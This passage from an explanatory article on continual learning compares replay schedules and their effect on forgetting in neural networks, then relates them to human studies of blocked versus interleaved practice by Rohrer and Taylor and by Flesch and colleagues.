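| Narrowing | 37.2 | −7.8 | 44.5 |

The model learned new tasks about equally well under all five schedules, so nearly all of the difference between them comes from forgetting. With widening gaps, replay comes early in each new task, when the weights change fastest. In another run on the same order, replaying only after each new task gave a final performance of 40.9 and a backward transfer of −6.9. The identity then gives a just-learned performance of 47.3, so the model learned the new tasks better but forgot more of the old ones.

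Deng and colleagues' 2025 paper *Unlocking the Power of Rehearsal in Continual Learning* compares two ways of replaying old data in overparameterised linear models. One mixes the old data into the new task, and the other revisits the old tasks one after another once the new task is finished. Revisiting did better when the tasks were less similar. The paper proposes a hybrid that mixes similar tasks and revisits dissimilar ones, so measured distances between tasks can help to plan replay as well as task order.

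### Practice schedules for people

In a 2007 study of human learning, Rohrer and Taylor compared blocked and mixed practice by teaching students to calculate the volumes of four unusual solids. Students who practised one solid at a time got 89% of the practice problems right, against 60% for students who practised shuffled problems. On a test a week later, the blocked group scored 20% and the shuffled group 63%. Some alternating task orders similarly give worse results just after each task is learned but better final results.

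People sometimes learn better from blocked practice, however. In a 2018 study by Flesch and colleagues, volunteers learned two rules for sorting pictures of trees, one based on the leaves and the other on the branches. Those who learned one rule at a time did better on a later test that mixed the rules than those who had trained on a mixture. Neural networks trained on the same blocks suffered catastrophic forgetting and needed interleaving. They forgot less when they had first learned, without labels, to represent how the trees varied.
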